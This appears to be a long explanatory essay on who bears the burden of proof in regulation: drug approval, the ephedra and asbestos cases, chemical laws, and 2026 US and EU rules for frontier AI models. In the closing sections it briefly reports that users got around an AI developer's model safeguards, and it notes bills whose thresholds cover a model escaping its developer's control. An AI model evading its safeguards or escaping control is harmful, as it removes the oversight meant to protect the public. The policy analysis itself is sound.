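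The estimated gains assume, as Peltzman's did, that drugs are worth roughly what people pay for them. The estimated losses include only drugs whose harm somebody noticed, so they would leave out a drug like encainide if nobody had run the trial that exposed its harm. Still, the paper describes 56,000 as an extreme upper bound, and the measured harm would have to be several times larger to reverse the result.

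Deadlines can also affect the quality of decisions. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008, Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to develop serious safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. That pattern would be expected if reviewers were rushing. FDA staff disputed the data in a reply to the journal, so the study is better treated as a reason for caution about deadlines than as an estimate of the harm they cause.

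A later reform suggests that money alone does not speed up drug approval. Generic drugs, which are copies of medicines whose patents have expired, also need FDA approval, though their makers need not repeat the trials. A 1984 law required the FDA to decide on each application within 180 days but set no penalty for missing the deadline. In 2012 Congress introduced fees for generic drugs to help fund its reviews. Mulligan (2021) reports in *Peltzman Revisited* that the median approval time then rose from 32 months to 42 months by 2015.

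In 2017 Congress renewed the fees and told the FDA to give priority to drugs with few competitors. The new commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, pursued the same aim. Generic approvals rose from 54 a month in the two years before his term to 73 a month during it, then fell to 61. Adjusted for inflation, retail prescription prices rose by 3.7% in the two years before his term and fell by 1.5% during it. They fell by another 5.1% in the two years after he left, even though approvals had slowed, so other factors also affected prices.

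Generic drugs make the harm from delay easier to see because there is little doubt that they work. Mulligan cites an FDA analysis in which a single generic sold for about 6% less than the brand, but with two generics on the market the discount was 48%. A patient who waits three years for the second generic pays nearly full price in the meantime for a drug that doctors have prescribed for decades, and the delay adds little protection.

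### A different error rate for each disease

The FDA usually expects a trial to have a false-positive rate of 2.5%, whether the drug is for pancreatic cancer or a mild skin complaint. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) argue that the rate should depend on how much harm each type of error would do. An earlier version, a working paper by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), explains how to calculate the rate.

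If the FDA approves a useless drug, every patient who takes it risks side effects for nothing. If it refuses a drug that works, every patient stays as ill as before. The authors gave each error a cost per patient on a scale from 0 (perfect health) to 1 (death). For a wrong approval they used 0.07 for every drug, based on national figures for the harm that medical treatment does. For a wrong refusal they used the severity of the disease:

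severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) ÷ (deaths + people with the disease)

Years lived with disability are weighted by severity, so a year with mild anaemia counts as 0.005 and a year with untreated terminal cancer as 0.519.

They also counted the harm done during a trial. Patients who take a useless drug suffer its side effects, and each additional patient enrolled delays an effective drug for everyone else. In their model, adding 1,000 patients to each group does 4% as much harm as refusing the drug altogether. They assumed an even chance that any given drug works, and looked for the trial with the lowest expected total harm.

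For a trial of a given size, the best threshold is:

z = d/2 − ln(c₂/c₁)/d

Here z is the number of standard errors by which a drug must beat the placebo to be approved, and d is the number by which a drug that works would beat it on average. The harm from approving a drug that doesn't work is c₁, and the harm from refusing one that does is c₂. For pancreatic cancer, c₂ is 0.71, about ten times c₁, and d is about 2.8 in the best trial. These values put z at about 0.6, compared with the usual 1.96, so a useless drug would pass about 28% of the time.

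| Disease | Severity | Patients in each group | Best false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

So the usual rule is too strict for the deadliest diseases and slightly too lax for some others. A person with pancreatic cancer has little to lose from a drug that does nothing. Most men with prostate cancer live with it for years, so side effects matter more to them. The severity figure is an average, however, so a man whose prostate cancer has spread may be closer to the first row of the table than to the last.

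The results also depend on the assumption that half of the drugs work. If only one in ten did, as in the earlier example of 10,000 candidate drugs, the same formula would give a false-positive rate of about 8% for pancreatic cancer in a trial of the same size. The usual rule, a 2.5% false-positive rate with 80% power, depends on the assumption just as much. If half of all candidates work, that rule makes sense only when a wrong approval is about five times as bad for each patient as a wrong refusal. If one in ten works, it makes sense when a wrong refusal is nearly twice as bad as a wrong approval. People who disagree about whether the FDA is too cautious may therefore agree about the value of a life but disagree about how many candidate drugs work.

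A looser standard could also lead companies to test worse drugs. If a useless cancer drug had a 28% chance of approval, a company could profit by running trials of compounds it had little faith in. The model treats the share of drugs that work as fixed, so it doesn't include this effect. It also leaves out the money that patients and insurers would spend on useless drugs.

The FDA has not adopted disease-by-disease error rates of this kind, but it has become more open to the Bayesian statistics behind them, which combine a trial's results with what researchers knew beforehand. By early 2026 the agency had issued draft guidance on using these methods in clinical trials. According to *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, the guidance treats this prior knowledge as information from before the study, whereas critics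 often see it as subjective belief. A sponsor using these methods would have to justify its initial estimate of how likely the drug was to work, which the usual rule lets it leave unstated.

### How much depends on values?

Seidman, a political scientist who reviewed this research in the 1970s, wrote that policymakers had given it an "exceedingly chilly reception". He thought nobody could know the risks and benefits precisely, and that weighing them depended on values people might not share.

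Some of the findings hold whether a person cares only about avoiding another thalidomide or only about patients waiting for treatment. The law made new drugs more expensive to develop, and Americans got many of them later than the British did. Large trials have repeatedly shown that promising drugs were useless or harmful.

They would disagree about whether patients were better off overall. Peltzman measured benefit by what buyers would pay, which gives little weight to a drug that saves a few poor patients. Counting years of life would give those patients more weight, but someone would still have to decide whether a death from a drug is worse than a death from a disease that a drug might have treated. Many people think it is, because the regulator allowed the drug and the patient trusted it. Someone who thinks it is much worse can defend the 1962 rules even if Peltzman was right about how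 many drugs they kept off the market.

The studies of the 1960s also can't separate the effects of the law's different parts. Congress introduced proof of effectiveness, control over clinical trials and approval without a time limit all at once, and the FDA's reviews grew longer in the same years. Congress later used user fees to shorten the wait while keeping the requirement for proof, so better evidence did not require all of the delay.

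Covid-19 vaccines are the most striking example. In 2020 companies tested them on tens of thousands of volunteers, and the FDA authorised the first ones within weeks of receiving the results. Mulligan estimates that the faster approval had unprecedented net benefits, partly because people who had no vaccine turned to untested remedies. But the virus was spreading so fast that a large trial could produce results in months, and governments had paid for much of the manufacturing in advance. A company testing a drug for a slow disease has neither advantage, so patients still have to wait for the evidence or take the drug without it.

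## What happens when the regulator has to prove harm?

Unlike with drugs, Congress left it to the government to show that a dietary supplement is dangerous, and until 2016 it did the same for most industrial chemicals. Under these rules the FDA took more than eleven years to remove the stimulant ephedra from the market, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) failed to ban most uses of asbestos, a known cause of cancer.

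### Ephedra

The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 regulates vitamins, minerals and herbs much like food. A company can sell a supplement without the FDA's approval, and it need not send the agency any safety evidence if the ingredient was already on sale in 1994. To remove a supplement, the FDA must show that it presents "a significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury" when people use it as the label suggests.

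Ephedra comes from plants that contain ephedrine and related stimulants, which raise blood pressure and speed up the heart. Companies sold it for weight loss and athletic performance, and by the industry's estimate Americans took up to 3 billion servings a year. The FDA received its first reports of illness in 1993 and published a warning in its medical bulletin in September 1994, a month before the supplements law passed.

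In June 1997 the FDA proposed to limit each serving to less than 8 milligrams of ephedrine compounds, to require a label warning against use for more than seven days, and to ban mixtures with other stimulants such as caffeine. Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office, objected that the agency had based the serving limit on only 13 reports of illness. The FDA withdrew the proposed limits on dose and duration in April 2000, although it had concluded a few days earlier that ephedra was a significant public health hazard.

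The reports were poor evidence because nobody had to make them. Crosse (2003), testifying for the audit office in *Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedra*, counted 2,277 reports to the FDA in ten years and cited an estimate that the agency hears of fewer than 1% of the illnesses linked to supplements. Metabolife, the leading seller, recorded 14,684 calls about health problems from 1997 to 2002, including 18 reports of heart attacks, 26 of strokes, 43 of seizures and five of deaths. The company had no duty to pass these on to the FDA. It also did not follow up systematically, so some records consist of a single word.

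The FDA already had more power over ephedrine in drugs than in supplements. In September 2001 it barred over-the-counter medicines that combined ephedrine with another stimulant or with a painkiller. Metabolife could still sell a supplement containing both ephedra and caffeine because the law required more from the agency to restrict a supplement, even though the science was the same for both products.

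That month Public Citizen, a consumer group, petitioned for a ban, citing 81 reported deaths. Little happened until February 2003, when Steve Bechler, a Baltimore Orioles pitcher, died after taking ephedra. The FDA announced a ban in December, by which time it had reports of 155 deaths. HeraldNet's *Bush administration to ban ephedra*, an Associated Press report, quotes Health Secretary Tommy Thompson complaining that the law imposed "a tremendous burden of proof". The ban took effect on 12 April 2004.

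The count of 155 deaths comes from reports, and some of those people would have died without taking ephedra. When the RAND Corporation reviewed the case files for the government, it looked for serious events in which the patient had recently taken ephedra or ephedrine and doctors had excluded other causes with reasonable certainty. It found 21, including deaths, strokes and heart attacks. Most files lacked the medical records needed to decide either way. Under drug law, that uncertainty would have counted against the seller.

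Public Citizen thought the FDA had enough evidence and authority in 2001 and was too timid to use them. The agency's own reading of the law partly supports this. The FDA's *Final Rule Declaring Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedrine Alkaloids Adulterated* (2004) argued that the government had to show only that a supplement's known and likely risks outweighed its benefits, not that it had injured any particular person. It also argued that a little short-term weight loss did not outweigh a risk of stroke. But the FDA could not be sure that a court would agree, and it had compiled more than 130,000 pages of evidence and comments by the time it acted.

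### Three years in court

Two manufacturers asked a federal court in New Jersey to block the ban as it took effect, but the judge declined to block it immediately. Nutraceutical, which had sold ephedra since 1988, sued in Utah. It argued that the FDA had no proof of harm from products with a recommended dose of 10 milligrams or less a day, and the district court agreed in 2005.

The Utah judge gave two reasons. First, weighing risks against benefits forced companies to show a benefit, which Congress had not required. Second, the FDA had not proved that a low dose was dangerous. The agency's experts had said they could not identify a safe dose, but the judge did not accept this as proof that every dose was unsafe. A drug company would have lost on the same evidence, because it has to show that its product is safe.

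The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision in *Nutraceutical Corporation v. von Eschenbach* (2006). It held that "unreasonable" requires comparing risks and benefits, and that the FDA had not shifted the burden to the companies because it had made the comparison itself, at its own expense. The government had to prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, the usual standard in civil lawsuits. The court deferred to the FDA's scientific judgment and found that the government had met that standard.

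Part of that evidence was indirect. Mario Inchiosa, a pharmacologist hired by the FDA, had estimated ephedrine's effects from a study of people injected intravenously with epinephrine, a related drug. Nutraceutical complained that this was weak evidence about low-dose pills. The court accepted the estimate alongside other studies, and noted that the scientific literature was limited because supplement makers did not have to submit data.

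Nutraceutical then argued that the FDA had given too little notice of its risk-benefit test, and lost again in the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah (*Nutraceutical Corp. v. Von Eschenbach*, 2007). In May 2007 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal from the Tenth Circuit's decision.

The ban stayed in place for most of the market during the litigation. Sales had already fallen from $1.3 billion in 2002 to an estimated $500 million in 2003, as retailers dropped the products, states passed their own bans and insurers refused to cover the makers.

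A 2006 law requires supplement companies to report serious illnesses to the FDA, which fixes the problem with Metabolife's telephone records. But as of 2026, companies still do not need the FDA's approval to sell a supplement, and the FDA has to prove that a supplement poses an unreasonable risk to remove it.

### Why the asbestos ban fell

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the EPA power to regulate industrial chemicals but let the roughly 60,000 already in use stay on the market. To restrict one, the EPA needed a "reasonable basis" to conclude that it presented an unreasonable risk, and had to choose the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection.

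Asbestos, a fireproof mineral fibre, looked like an easy first target because it causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. The EPA began work in 1979, reviewed more than a hundred studies, and concluded that no level of exposure was safe. In 1989 it banned nearly all asbestos products in three stages. It expected the ban to save 202 lives by 2000, or 148 if lives saved later counted for less, and to cost $450 million to $800 million.

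In the Fifth Circuit's *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court threw most of the rule out. The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous. They objected to how the EPA had justified a ban, which was the most burdensome measure the Act allowed:

- The EPA had compared a ban with doing nothing more. It had not worked out how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace controls would save, or at what cost, so it could not show that a milder rule would fail.
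- It had not properly assessed the substitutes. Some were themselves known to cause cancer, and a study the EPA had commissioned raised doubts about whether asbestos-free replacement brakes would be safe on older cars.
- It had counted lives saved only up to 2000, and then used the unmeasured later benefits to justify very high costs.

The court then looked at the products one by one. Banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives at $43 million to $76 million each, and banning shingles would save a third of a life for at least $23 million. These were the worst cases, and the rule as a whole would cost roughly $2 million to $5 million per life saved, because brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the benefit and were comparatively cheap to replace. The 2000 cut-off also led to an undercount of asbestos deaths, since the cancers take decades to appear.

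The EPA had offered a waiver that a company could apply for to keep using asbestos if no good substitute appeared in time. The court said this would make the company justify the exemption, although the Act required the EPA to justify the ban.

The Fifth Circuit left the ban in place for products that companies had already stopped making. The EPA did not appeal to the Supreme Court, and Rothschild (2024) recounts that it did not try to prohibit a chemical's use under the Act again until Congress amended the law. Ten years of work on asbestos had not been enough, so the agency had little reason to start on a chemical it knew less about.

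### Evidence of risk before evidence of risk

The EPA lacked the data to consider banning most chemicals. The Act let it order a company to test a chemical, but only after finding that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk", or that companies made it in large quantities and people or the environment were substantially exposed. It then had to issue a formal rule, which usually took years. So the EPA often needed evidence of risk before it could require the tests that would show whether a chemical was dangerous. By 2005 it had required testing of fewer than 200 of the chemicals already in use.

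New chemicals came under a rule much like the 1938 drug law. A company had to notify the EPA 90 days before production and could go ahead if the agency did not object. The company had to submit any existing test results but didn't have to run any tests, and only about 15% of notices contained health or safety data.

Another section of the Act required a company to tell the EPA at once if it learned that a chemical posed a substantial risk. The rule was sensible, but it gave companies a reason not to test their chemicals, since testing might reveal a risk they would have to report.

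### The 2016 amendment

In 2016 Congress rewrote the Act with support from both parties. It removed the "least burdensome" requirement and told the EPA to ignore cost when judging whether a risk is unreasonable. The agency can now order tests without first finding a risk.

The biggest change was that a company may not start producing a new chemical until the EPA has made a finding about it. If the EPA finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, production can begin. If the EPA has insufficient information, it must restrict the chemical until it has more. If the EPA misses its deadline, it refunds the company's fee, but the company must keep waiting. As in drug law after 1962, the product now stays off the market if the regulator does not act.

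The new rule also brought delays. Richard Engler, a chemist who testified for an industry coalition in March 2026, said the EPA now restricts the vast majority of new chemicals, including some biodegradable ones that its own programme lists as safer ingredients. He blamed vague wording in the law more than missing data. Michal Freedhoff, who ran the EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, pointed to staffing. About a quarter of the agency's staff had left in a year, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026).

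Both complaints may be right. When a company cannot sell a product until an agency answers, a slow agency delays the sale. As with the drug lag, the company may also give up or produce somewhere else. Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota said chemical firms were doing so.

Republicans in both houses have drafted bills to speed up chemical reviews. The New Lede's *EPA official touts controversial TSCA reforms* describes a House draft from January 2026 that would let the EPA fast-track chemicals already approved in certain other countries. According to The New Lede's *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical reviews; Dems cite health risks*, the Senate draft would exempt some chemicals made in small amounts or slightly less toxic than one already in use. It would also replace the words "will not present any unreasonable risk" with "is not likely to present an unreasonable risk". The 2016 law already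 uses the softer phrase for its main finding on new chemicals, so the change seems to matter mostly for exemptions from full review. SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026) reports that more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate in August 2026 not to weaken the Act.

The amendment made the EPA evaluate old chemicals on a schedule, but the agency still has to do the evaluations and show that a risk is unreasonable. The National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the agency was falling further behind its deadlines and was under a court order to finish ten evaluations by the end of the year. Its power to charge companies fees was due to lapse in the autumn. In 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies still imported. By mid-2026 that rule was awaiting a decision from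 the Fifth Circuit, which had rejected the first ban 35 years earlier.

### "No data, no market"

The European Union went further on old chemicals, closing a similar gap in 2007. Until then, companies did not have to test the roughly 100,000 substances that were on the market before September 1981. Governments picked 141 of them for detailed assessment and worked through these slowly. Companies had to test newer substances, which gave them a reason to keep using the old ones.

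The EU's REACH regulation, in force since June 2007, ended this distinction. Article 5 is titled "No data, no market". Anyone who makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply information on its hazards, with more tests required at higher volumes. Companies had until May 2018 to register the last group of existing substances, and by then they had registered more than 20,000 substances in total.

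When a company registers a substance under REACH, the agency checks that the file is complete, and if it raises no objection within three weeks, the company can go ahead. Registration does not require anyone to agree that the substance is safe, and the authorities usually still have to show an unacceptable risk before they can restrict it. REACH therefore gives companies the burden of production and leaves most of the burden of persuasion with the government. The exception is a list of especially dangerous substances, which companies may use only with permission.

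Companies paid billions of euros to register chemicals under REACH, and small firms found it hardest. Many of the files had gaps, so the EU raised the share that the European Chemicals Agency must check for compliance from 5% to 20%. So many firms applied for permission to keep using chromium compounds that in 2023 the European Commission asked for a general restriction to replace the individual applications. In 2020 the Commission promised a wider revision of REACH and then repeatedly postponed it. In 2026 a company still has to register a substance before selling it.

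### Who pays to find out?

A company that is allowed to sell a product without testing it has a financial reason not to test. Suppose it expects to earn $50 million from a product, a proper safety study costs $2 million, and the study has a one in ten chance of finding a harm serious enough to end sales. If the law doesn't require the study, running it costs the company $7 million on average, which is the $2 million fee plus $5 million for the one in ten chance of losing $50 million. If the law requires the study before the product can be sold, running it earns the company $43 million on average.

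If a harmful version of the product would do $400 million of damage, learning whether the product is harmful is worth up to $40 million on average to the people at risk. But that benefit is spread over perhaps a million customers, none of whom would pay for a $2 million study alone, so the government has to pay for the research or go without it. The FDA hired Inchiosa and the National Institutes of Health commissioned RAND, but no agency could do the same for 60,000 chemicals.

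A company may also test its product to reassure customers or because it fears lawsuits. Ephedra's sellers cited published trials in its defence, though the FDA thought one of them raised new concerns about blood pressure. Lawsuits helped drive ephedra makers out of business before the ban. But a person who sues must usually show that the product caused the injury, which is hard if nobody has studied it, so lawsuits work best after someone else has produced the evidence.

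### Differences other than the burden

Supplements and chemicals differ from drugs in ways that could explain part of the contrast. A company that proves a new drug works can usually rely on a patent to earn back the cost of the trials. Nobody can patent a plant that people have used for centuries, so if one firm had paid for a large ephedra trial, its competitors could have used the results too. Supplements might therefore be poorly studied no matter who has the burden of proof.

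Chemicals are harder to test than drugs. A patient takes a known dose of a drug for a known reason, and researchers can give half the patients a placebo. Researchers cannot ethically expose people to a suspected carcinogen for thirty years, and one chemical may have hundreds of uses with different exposures. The EPA would have faced these problems even if industry had carried the burden of proof.

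The outcome of the asbestos case depended on more than the burden of proof. The least-burdensome clause required the EPA to rule out every milder option, which is much harder than proving harm. Without that clause, or with more sympathetic judges, the ban might have survived and the 1976 Act might have a better reputation.

Ephedra and asbestos are famous because they were harmful. A fair comparison would also include the many supplements that people bought cheaply and without delay because nobody had to prove them safe, and the useful chemicals that reached factories sooner. Most of these have no good studies of benefit or harm, so nobody can say how much people gained from getting them sooner or more cheaply.

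The most informative comparisons are between different rules for the same product. The FDA could stop companies from mixing ephedrine with caffeine in medicines more than two years before it could stop them from doing so in supplements. European authorities chose 141 old chemicals to assess when they were responsible for the work, and companies filed data on more than 20,000 once they had to do so to sell them. Most of those files did not exist before 2007, though many were incomplete.

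## Who has to prove what before an AI model is released?

No law in force in the United States or the European Union requires a company to get a regulator's approval before it releases a general-purpose AI model. Some laws make the developer assess its model and publish the results, but the developer can release the model even if the results are inconclusive. Several bills before Congress at the start of December 2026 would let officials stop a release, and most would require the government to show that the model is dangerous. The American AI Security Act would instead make developers wait for a review. The wait would end at a fixed deadline even if the review was unfinished, much as drug applications took effect automatically under the 1938 Act.

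Most of these rules apply only to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The threshold differs by law, but it usually depends on how much computing power was used in training and how much money the developer earns or spends.

Suppose a developer has trained Merrow, an imaginary frontier model, and wants to know whether it would help amateurs attack a water plant. The developer recruits 600 people with no hacking experience and asks each to break into a simulated plant. Half use Merrow and half use an ordinary search engine. Three people succeed with Merrow and one succeeds with the search engine. These are the same numbers as the liver injuries in the Verafen trial, and they are just as inconclusive. A law modelled on the 1962 amendments would keep Merrow off the market until the developer had better evidence.

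### Voluntary checks and an export letter

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, directs several agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for examining new models before release. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government can choose together.

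The developer can opt out at every stage. It does not have to ask whether Merrow is covered, or hand the model over if it is. If the developer does hand Merrow over, the government need not reach a conclusion and gains no power to stop the release. Under its own terms, nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use the order as a legal basis for licensing, though Congress could still pass a licensing law and an agency could still use powers it already had. The agencies had until 1 August to design the scheme. The government has not published it, so outsiders cannot tell what evidence developers would be asked to provide.

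The Commerce Department used an existing power that same month. Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that the department sent a letter to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, requiring export licences for its Mythos and Fable models after researchers found that users could get around the models' safeguards. Mills calls this the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to a model's weights, the trained parameters that determine how it behaves. *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, also mentions White House "clampdowns" on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both accounts are brief and secondhand, so they are weaker evidence than the text of the order.

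An export licence works like premarket approval for foreign customers, because the company cannot supply them until the government approves. In that respect, a letter to one company was closer to the 1962 rule than anything in the executive order. But drug law applies a published standard to every sponsor and gives a rejected sponsor a hearing and an appeal. A company that objects to an export decision has far less recourse, because Congress exempted most such decisions from the usual court review.

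On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police". The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor might raise concerns about Merrow, but the developer would still decide whether to release it.

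### State laws and the EU AI Act

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish their assessment of those risks for each new frontier model by the time they release it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

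None of the three states requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a model. In California, the developer could publish Merrow's results and release the model the same day. The state can seek a fine if the developer publishes nothing or makes a false statement about catastrophic risk, but it would have to prove the breach. The developer also decides which tests to run, so it carries only part of the burden of production.

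The EU's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, and it adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, then evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. If a developer thinks its model passes the threshold without posing systemic risk, it bears the burden of persuading the Commission of that.

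The European Commission has to prove that a model is too dangerous to remain available. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can require a developer to reduce a risk if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

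Merrow's results might lead the Commission to ask for access and run a larger test, but on their own they would hardly count as a substantiated concern. Europeans could use the model until the Commission acted. The burden of persuasion stays mostly with the authorities, as it does under REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. But REACH requires a company to register its data before selling a chemical, while the AI Act does not require a developer to file its safety tests before releasing a model.

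### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal in Congress is H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July. It turns one part of their earlier, broader draft, the Great American AI Act, into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

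The bill covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its requirements increase with the size of the company:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model before or at the moment of release, including any assessments of catastrophic risk made under its safety framework.
- A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish that framework, follow it and pay for a yearly outside audit.
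- A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also hire an independent verifier. The verifier sees unredacted records and reports at least every six months.

This is a heavy burden of production. The verifier sends its reports to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the government would not depend on the developer to pass on bad news. The FDA, by contrast, largely depends on a drug's sponsor to do so.

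The bill requires premarket approval only for verifiers. Before a verifier can start work, the Commerce Department must find that it is independent of the industry and that its methods are adequate, but no one has to prove anything comparable before releasing a model. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to fall short, unless it shows that it spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer ignored it.

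The verifier judges whether the developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Drug law also weighs benefits against risks, but a drug's sponsor has to prove the benefit in controlled trials, whereas here anticipated benefits are enough.

The standard could be quite lenient. Suppose Merrow's developer expects the model to bring users $1 billion in benefits, and the only catastrophe considered is an attack costing $2 billion. The benefits outweigh the expected loss if the chance of that attack is below one half. If the attack would cost $100 billion, the chance must be below 1%. A test of 600 volunteers cannot establish either figure, so much would depend on the verifier's assumptions.

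If the verifier is not satisfied, the developer has fourteen days to describe what it will do, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The developer faces fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing to hire a verifier, denying it access or failing to report. The bill sets no fine for missing the standard, although the Commerce Department could require corrective action through its regulations. Unless those regulations or the developer's own framework prevented it, Merrow could go on sale while the verifier still had doubts.

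The Secretary of Commerce could stop Merrow only by issuing an emergency order, which requires an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon, a cyberattack, a serious crime or the model evading control. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, and it takes effect as soon as the developer receives it.

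Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order against Merrow on 1 March 2027. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and if it asks on the last day, the Secretary must decide by 10 April. At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The provisional order lapses on 15 April at the latest. If the Secretary replaces it that day with a final order, the final order lapses on 14 July unless he makes a new finding based on the facts at the time.

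The government therefore carries the burden of persuasion, but the burden is light. The Secretary can appoint the hearing officer, and a federal court can overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. A Secretary determined to block Merrow on weak evidence might succeed for a while. Inaction favors the developer, because an order expires unless it is renewed, and the model can then return.

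The bill would also make this procedure the only way for anyone in the government, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This might prevent another letter like the one Anthropic received in June, if the government cited such a risk as its reason.

### Waiting for the NSA

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, thinks the government should examine powerful models before anyone can use them. He announced the American AI Security Act on 18 September 2026 and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. The bill is now with the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees.

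According to the government technology news outlet MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again after any substantial modification. They would also have to provide information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days for its review, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

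Suppose Merrow's developer submits the model on 1 March 2027. The NSA has until 31 March to respond, or 30 April with the extension. If it recommends on 20 April that Merrow refuse requests about water plants, the developer generally has to add that safeguard before releasing the model. If the NSA has said nothing by 1 May, the developer can release Merrow even if no official has looked at the three successful break-ins.

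The bill repeats the main weakness of the 1938 drug law and allows less time for review, since the NSA's longest possible review would be only as long as the FDA's ordinary one. Kelsey got around the FDA's deadline by treating the thalidomide application as incomplete. The Commerce Department has yet to write the regulations that would determine whether the NSA could do the same and what standard of proof would apply.

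The NSA would have an advantage over Kelsey because it could test the model itself instead of relying on the developer's reports. This would divide the burden of production between the developer and the government. Gottheimer said in November that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on such organisations.

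During the review period, the burden of persuasion falls partly on the developer, because it has to satisfy the NSA's recommendations. But the NSA would be looking for dangerous abilities, and a reviewer who cannot tell whether Merrow has one may have nothing specific to recommend. The doubt would then favour release, whereas under drug law the reviewer would refuse approval.

In a June 2026 policy blueprint, OpenAI reportedly proposed a similar rule that would allow release if the government had not finished its review in time. A bill to create an AI Safety Board would provide 45 days of access to a model.

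### Asking a judge

Anthropic has written a bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), an early November summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the bill as an early draft based on a policy framework the company published in June. That framework covers only developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or yearly AI research spending above $1 billion.

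These developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, and tell the Commerce Department about major incidents. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to report it within 72 hours.

The government could block a model only if it foresaw near-term harm that met the FRONTIER Act's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The harm would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

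The government would still bear the burden of persuasion, and the model would remain available until the judge agreed to halt it. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the order takes effect first and the developer has to challenge it. For Merrow, the department's evidence would be four successful break-ins among 600 volunteers, only three of them by people using the model. A judge would probably refuse to halt the model on that basis.

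Before 1938, the government also had to go to court to remove a medicine. Anthropic's draft is considerably stricter, because danger alone would be enough for a case, and the government could bring it before anyone was hurt. The department would also have better evidence than the FDA had against ephedra, since Metabolife could legally keep thousands of complaints to itself. But the department could still lose, as the EPA did when it defended its asbestos ban in court with more than a hundred studies.

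In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. According to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, he also said that Anthropic would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with desks and badges. The evaluators would learn much more about a model than an official would from reading a file, but access alone would not let them stop a release.

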